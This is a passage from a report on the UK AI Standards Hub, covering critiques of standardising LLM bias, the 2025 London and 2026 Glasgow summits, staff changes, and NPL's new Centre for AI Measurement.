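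The paper admits that institutes like NPL have much less money and fewer staff than the large technology companies, and that scientific rigour makes it hard for them to work quickly. It says they shouldn't try to compete with those companies, that checking AI systems continuously is probably a job for other organisations, and that most institutes will need partners who understand the social effects of AI. But NPL planned to offer testing and evaluation services, so it had an interest in persuading companies that they needed such services.

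All of NPL's worked projects concern AI systems with a narrow task and a fairly clear right answer. A mammogram, for example, either shows a tumour or doesn't, though doctors sometimes need a biopsy to find out. There is no comparable way to check a language model's answer to a question about immigration, and people will disagree about what a good answer would be. The paper doesn't explain how its methods would apply to such systems.

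### Can standards keep up?

Jacquet had told the Kyoto session that standards were an "agile tool" for international governance, a phrase United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* had used in the title of a post several years earlier. But an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. A committee that started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have finished between May 2024 and November 2025.

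The most thorough test of the Hub's case was *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi. They used bias in large language models as their case study and interviewed 50 experts, who wrote standards, worked at rival organisations, or used standards in government and business. They wanted this range because standards bodies have an interest in producing more standards. One interviewee said that to some of the people who write standards, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

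Their interviewees thought standards could play some role, but most AI standards had low take-up, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception. Roberts and Ziosi explain this by comparing AI with railways. Railway companies adopt a common track gauge without much encouragement, because a train that doesn't fit the track is useless. But a biased language model still works well for its developer, because the harm falls on other people. This weakens Rhode's case for voluntary adoption, which assumes that companies gain enough from a shared standard to follow it.

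Certificates might give AI companies a reason to follow standards, but developers update language models so often that a certificate could soon be out of date. In some industries a few very large buyers can require their suppliers to get certified, whereas the buyers of language models are spread across almost every sector. Interviewees also said that several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. That may be changing, as OpenAI has a lead for AI standards, who appears on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*.

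Many interviewees doubted that technical committees could settle questions of value. One cited the American "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

If a recruitment tool shortlists 50 out of 100 men and 42 out of 100 women, the women's rate is 84% of the men's, and the tool passes a test that requires at least 80%. But with so few applicants, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 114%, so the test can't reliably show whether the tool meets the threshold. The metrologists at NPL could calculate that range and how many more applicants it would take to find out, but they couldn't determine whether 80% is the right threshold or whether comparing success rates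 is the right way to define fairness.

Language models make this harder still. Earlier AI systems mostly sorted people or things into categories, and researchers could count the results. A language model can write a story that stereotypes people without deciding who gets what. Roberts and Ziosi point out that committees wrote many existing standards on bias with the older systems in mind.

They also found a conflict between speed and inclusion, both of which the Hub wanted. Some interviewees said that bringing in more people had slowed the committees down, because newcomers reopened questions that were almost settled. One estimated that it takes over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, about as long as it takes to write the quickest standards. Another contrasted people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle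 to find five hours. Training helps newcomers learn the process but doesn't give them more time for it, so Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants. They name the Hub's pilot scheme for gathering comments on draft standards as a model for wider participation, though some civil society interviewees thought they would have little influence without full committee membership.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should leave the newest technical problems to others. A standard might require a developer to test its model for bias before release and after every major update, and to keep the results. A separate, more detailed document, which they call a specification, would set out which test to use and on what data. The specifications would come from faster organisations, such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops benchmarks, and the AI safety institutes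 that several governments have set up. Standards bodies would work more closely with these organisations and rely on them informally for the technical detail.

The proposal gives standards a smaller role than Ostmann did in Kyoto, where he said they would supply the detail that principles lacked. Under the proposal, standards for a language model would supply procedures, and most of the detail would have to come from elsewhere. Much of the important work would happen outside the bodies that the Hub concentrated on, which supports the position of the man from the internet standards coalition.

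Roberts and Ziosi provide good evidence of how standards committees work, which outsiders can rarely see, but weaker evidence that their conclusion applies more widely. They acknowledge that one case study can't represent all of AI governance, and fairness is probably among the hardest subjects they could have chosen. Committees might find it easier to agree on how to protect a model from theft, for example. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that ISO's fast-track procedures could let companies capture the process, but some of the faster organisations they want to rely on are industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum. If a standard only requires companies to run a test, those that help write the test could make the standard easier to meet.

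Nobody from the Hub seems to have answered the paper directly. The closest thing to a response is the programme of the Hub's second summit, which considered how to make standards more agile without making them less reliable, according to *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI* by VSL, the Dutch measurement institute. VSL thought measurement could help determine when an AI system is "good enough". It can, but someone also has to choose the threshold, as the recruitment example shows.

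In its position paper, NPL comes fairly close to Roberts and Ziosi's view, accepting that measurement institutes are slow and should leave some work to partners. The obvious partner in Britain was the government's AI Safety Institute. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) list standards as one of the three core functions of such institutes and note that critics worried about overlap with existing standards bodies. They put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030, compared with about £1.3 million for the Hub's pilot. The institute therefore had far more capacity to develop detailed tests for new models, while BSI had the seat at ISO. Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between safety institutes and standards bodies appeared weak.

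## Two summits and a change of leadership, 2025 to 2026

The Hub held its first Global Summit in London in March 2025, bringing together safety institutes and standards bodies. It held a second in Glasgow a year later. By then Ostmann had left the Turing, and NPL had won a government contract for a research centre of its own.

### London, March 2025

The theme of the London summit was "Advancing AI governance through standards", according to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025*. The Hub organised the event with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 100 partner organisations. Ostmann opened it with Stacie Hoffmann of NPL and David Cuckow of BSI, then gave a talk on the Hub's work, especially its international side. Maggie Jones, a British minister, and Roberto Viola, who ran the European Commission's digital department, gave keynotes,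 and the heads of the IEC and ETSI joined a panel.

Much of the first day was about whether standards can make different countries' laws compatible. The OECD's science director said in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (Sheehan, 2025) that his organisation wanted countries' rules to be compatible enough for companies to operate AI systems across borders, but not identical. He argued that standards can help with this only if countries first agree on basic concepts, such as what counts as an AI system or an "AI incident". If one country counted a chatbot's bad medical advice as an incident only when someone was hurt, and another counted all bad advice, their incident reports wouldn't be comparable even if companies in both followed the same reporting standard. Ostmann then discussed the subject with officials from the EU's AI Office and the OECD, a Korean economist,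 and his Turing colleague David Leslie.

The second day covered foundation models and began with a talk by Marta Ziosi on the gaps in standards for large language models, the subject of her paper with Roberts. The next panel included the heads of MLCommons, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Roberts and Ziosi wanted standards bodies to work with these faster organisations. Ziosi later joined Ostmann on a panel with experts from Japan's AI safety institute and a Chinese research academy. The Hub had given one of its most thorough critics a prominent place and invited the right people to discuss her proposal, though taking part did not commit them to working together.

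### Ostmann's move to the LSE

The Hub's web page on the March 2025 London summit lists speakers' later jobs, so it shows Ostmann at the LSE and Hoffmann as head of a centre that did not yet exist. *Driving Global AI Cooperation* (2025), published that May on the blog of Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a Philippine government undersecretary who attended, is a better source for titles at the time. It lists Ostmann as Director of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation at the Turing. Ana Alania, who spoke on two panels, was a research manager there.

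By the Glasgow summit in March 2026, Ostmann was a Distinguished Policy Fellow in the LSE's Data Science Institute, so he moved at some point in the year between the summits. There seems to be no public statement of exactly when or why he left the Turing, which does not appear to have named a successor.

His job at LSE resembles his old one at the Turing, but without the Hub. According to LSE's *Dr Florian Ostmann*, he is responsible for projects on "regulatory and non-regulatory governance mechanisms for AI", and for wider work on the policy implications of emerging technologies. The UN Global Compact's speaker biography, *Dr. Florian Ostmann*, describes his portfolio at the Turing in nearly the same words, with the Hub as one part of it. He also belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and to a World Economic Forum working group on governance and regulation. The Hub's website lists him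 under LSE, but this doesn't show that he still works for the Hub, because the site profiles outside speakers in the same way as staff.

The Turing was reorganising during this period, but there is no public evidence on whether that is why he left. The governance team lost at least two senior members within a year, counting Alania, who moved to NPL. Arcangelo Leone De Castris stayed and spoke in Glasgow. Rosamund Powell and Uzma Chaudhry still have Turing profiles on the AI Standards Hub's website, but the page may be a poor guide to who works there now, because another profile on it contains only placeholder Latin text.

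### Glasgow, March 2026

The second summit, "Building confidence in AI: Standards, measurement and assurance in practice", took place on 16 and 17 March 2026. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* lists 67 speakers, compared with 62 in London. The table counts the speakers who worked for the Hub's partner organisations at the time.

| | London, 2025 | Glasgow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partners | OECD, UN human rights office, Partnership on AI | The same three, The Data Lab and Responsible Ai UK |
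| Speakers from the Turing | 5 | 3 |
| Speakers from BSI | 3 | 5 |
| Speakers from NPL | 3 | 7 |
| Speakers from UKAS | 1 | 2 |

NPL's larger share partly reflects the theme, since NPL specialises in measurement. Glasgow's programme had fewer heads of organisations than London's and no UK government minister, but more people who build, buy or test AI, from companies such as AstraZeneca, Deloitte and Google DeepMind. It included sessions on healthcare, transport and national infrastructure. In London, nothing else was scheduled during the human rights panel. The equivalent session in Glasgow overlapped with the main workshop on assurance, although Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office gave the opening keynote there.

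Chris Nathan, a policy fellow, gave the welcome for the Turing, alongside Cuckow, Sundeep Bhandari of NPL and Suzi Daley of UKAS. Nathan also spoke on a panel about autonomous transport. Adam Sobey, one of the Turing's mission directors, represented it on the closing panel of senior people from the partner organisations. Ostmann might have filled these roles a year earlier, but neither Nathan nor Sobey seems to have his former job.

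Ostmann was on a panel about what AI regulation can't do, or isn't best placed to do, with speakers from the OECD, the African Union, the CMA and the Partnership on AI. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that Ostmann said standards help companies comply with regulation and also complement it by "performing functions that regulation can't perform". He had said something similar in Kyoto in 2023, and the argument still depends on companies wanting to follow a voluntary standard.

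Late standards can also delay regulation that depends on them. In London, Viola had said the EU AI Act's success relied on technical standards to define how companies should comply. A year later, White reported, some organisations in the EU were arguing they couldn't comply effectively because the promised standards hadn't arrived. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing the standards, gave a talk in Glasgow on what should come next. With those standards nearly finished, he expected attention to widen from managing risk to measuring quality, including how well a system performs. Buyers could then compare products more easily, but committees would have to agree on meaningful measures for many different uses.

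Luis Aranda, an OECD economist on Ostmann's panel, made the related complaint that standards describe what good AI looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". This is a little unfair, since some standards do specify tests, but it fits the standards on management and procedure that have had the most attention.

### Who wants assurance?

NPL and the Partnership on AI ran the assurance workshop together. Pratt, one of the organisers, wrote in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that organisations using AI rarely pay an independent firm to check it. He blamed unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what such firms offer, and companies' reluctance to expose their systems to outsiders. Organisations that do pay for a check mostly do so before the system goes into use. Assurance firms said that monitoring afterwards was the service customers asked for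 least. That is a serious gap for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, because they can fail in ways that only appear in use. ISO was still in the early stages of planning its guidance on agents.

The organisers asked participants which policies would do most to increase demand. Of the 76 people who answered, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and reporting of incidents. The difference was roughly 35 people against 31, too small to show which option participants as a whole preferred. Many of those present sell or study assurance and would benefit if the law required it. Even so, it is striking that legislation was the most popular answer at a summit about voluntary standards. Ostmann had asked for reporting requirements in 2023, and Parliament still hadn't passed any for AI developers.

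Pratt also thought that detailed standards for the most advanced models would soon be out of date. He preferred standards that set out how to run a rigorous evaluation, with assessors who have the authority to use their own judgement. Roberts and Ziosi had reached a similar view about procedure. But relying more on assessors' judgement also makes their competence more important.

### A fourth partner

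UKAS checks whether assessors are competent. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, spoke in London on the final panel about assurance, when the Hub still had three partners. In Glasgow, UKAS helped welcome delegates, and the programme listed it as a partner organisation on the closing panel.

The partners have been vague about what changed. The AI Standards Hub now describes UKAS among the organisations behind it, directly below a sentence that still calls the Hub a partnership of three. NPL likewise calls itself one of three lead partners. UKAS's notice of the Glasgow summit reads much like one from a guest. It said UKAS was "pleased to highlight" the event and that members of its external affairs team would be there to answer questions. UKAS probably joined between the two summits, in a smaller role than the founders, but no announcement of the terms seems to exist.

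UKAS's arrival still makes sense, because BSI covered the writing of standards and NPL covered measurement, but the Hub had nobody to represent accreditation. But UKAS needs something to assess a firm against. If there is no agreed test for a language model, UKAS can check a certifier's procedures and staff but will find it hard to judge whether the certifier's results are right.

### The people at BSI and NPL

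At BSI, Cuckow has the widest brief, directing digital standards work that ranges from AI and cyber security to privacy and cloud computing. David Bell is director of standards policy. In Glasgow he was unusually frank about the pressure on organisations like his own, saying, according to White, that "AI is testing the system like nothing else ever has" and that the way they work "has got to change". In the remarks White reported, he didn't say how. Laura Bishop leads on AI and cyber security, the area that Matilda Rhode covered in 2023. The AI Standards Hub describes Bishop as a cyberpsychologist with a doctorate in what makes people vulnerable to cyber attacks. Her session in Glasgow was about whether workers have the skills to question an AI system's output. Sahar Danesh still handles relations with government.

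Before Hoffmann joined NPL, she was head of digital standards at DSIT, where she oversaw the Hub for the government, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. She now runs NPL's data science and AI department as well as its new centre. Paul Duncan has been the technical lead for NPL's part in the Hub since 2022 and is one of the few people to have stayed in the same role since the start. He works on data quality and on how errors build up in complicated systems, and co-chairs an international group trying to standardise how measurement institutes handle data quality. Alania manages the development and delivery of NPL's AI programmes. Her move gave NPL someone who knew the policy side of the Hub's work, which had been the Turing's speciality.

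### The Centre for AI Measurement

The government announced the Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026. NPL had been preparing for it, and held a two-day scientific meeting on AI measurement in October 2025. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meeting. The centre is meant to help companies find and reduce the risks of AI systems before they cause harm, and to get new assurance tools to market faster (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*).

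The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), sets out four tasks:

- NPL must set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing AI.
- It must carry out research on how to evaluate AI systems and measure their performance, with a focus on "highly capable" ones.
- It must help companies develop and check new assurance products.
- It must coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

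The first three tasks go well beyond what the Hub does. A hospital that wants to buy a tumour-detection tool could use the Hub to find a relevant standard and understand what a certificate covers. The Centre would work on the test itself, for instance how many scans it needs, how to report the uncertainty, and whether a result from one hospital applies in another. The last question matters because people may use the same system with different data, in different ways of working and with different amounts of human oversight, as Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. The fourth task overlaps with the Hub's community work, and it isn't clear how NPL will divide the two.

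The focus on highly capable systems is also a change for NPL, whose earlier projects mostly dealt with narrow tools. The Centre's hardest scientific question is probably whether NPL's methods can be adapted to a general-purpose model that writes advice or carries out tasks.

The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about eight times what the government gave the Hub's pilot, and nearly the whole of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, judging by the figure in ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. The four-year term may matter as much as the money, since the Hub's partners had complained that a six-month pilot made long-term goals impossible. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative. That claim is plausible because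 NPL is the UK's only national measurement institute, though universities and private firms also develop tests for AI.

The published targets are modest and include at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet both without anyone adopting its methods. Counting the tests that assurance firms or standards committees had adopted would be more informative, but would take longer to produce results.

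In September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL opened a call for evidence on which testing problems the Centre should tackle first. It closed on 9 October, and the official launch followed on 10 November at NPL's site in Teddington. Duncan was due to give a talk on "AI measurement protocols in action", and Alania to chair a panel on priorities for the assurance industry. The Turing's speaker was Christopher Burr, who leads research on testing AI for critical infrastructure such as air traffic control. A deputy director of the AI Security Institute was also on the programme. Nobody from the staff of BSI or UKAS was on it, although Adam Leon Smith, deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee, took part. The Centre will need both organisations if its methods are to become part of standards and certificates.

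### The Hub's money and staff

Far less is public about the Hub's own finances. The Hub says that the government supports it through DSIT, and the trade association techUK describes it as government-funded, but neither gives an amount. The £1.3 million for the pilot still seems to be the only published figure. The government has remained interested in standards, and DSIT hosted the first UK Digital Standards Summit in the same building on the afternoon the Glasgow summit ended.

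It is also uncertain which department will look after the Hub. Catherine Page, who gave the government's keynote at the Centre's launch, has moved from DSIT to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where she works on AI adoption. The Hub's website still names DSIT.

The partners have not published how many people work on the Hub. Those who probably do include Duncan and Danesh, who have been involved since the early years, and Leone De Castris, who supports it from the Turing. NPL now employs Hoffmann and Alania as well as Duncan, and has a four-year budget for closely related work. The Turing led the Hub at its launch, and nobody has announced a change.
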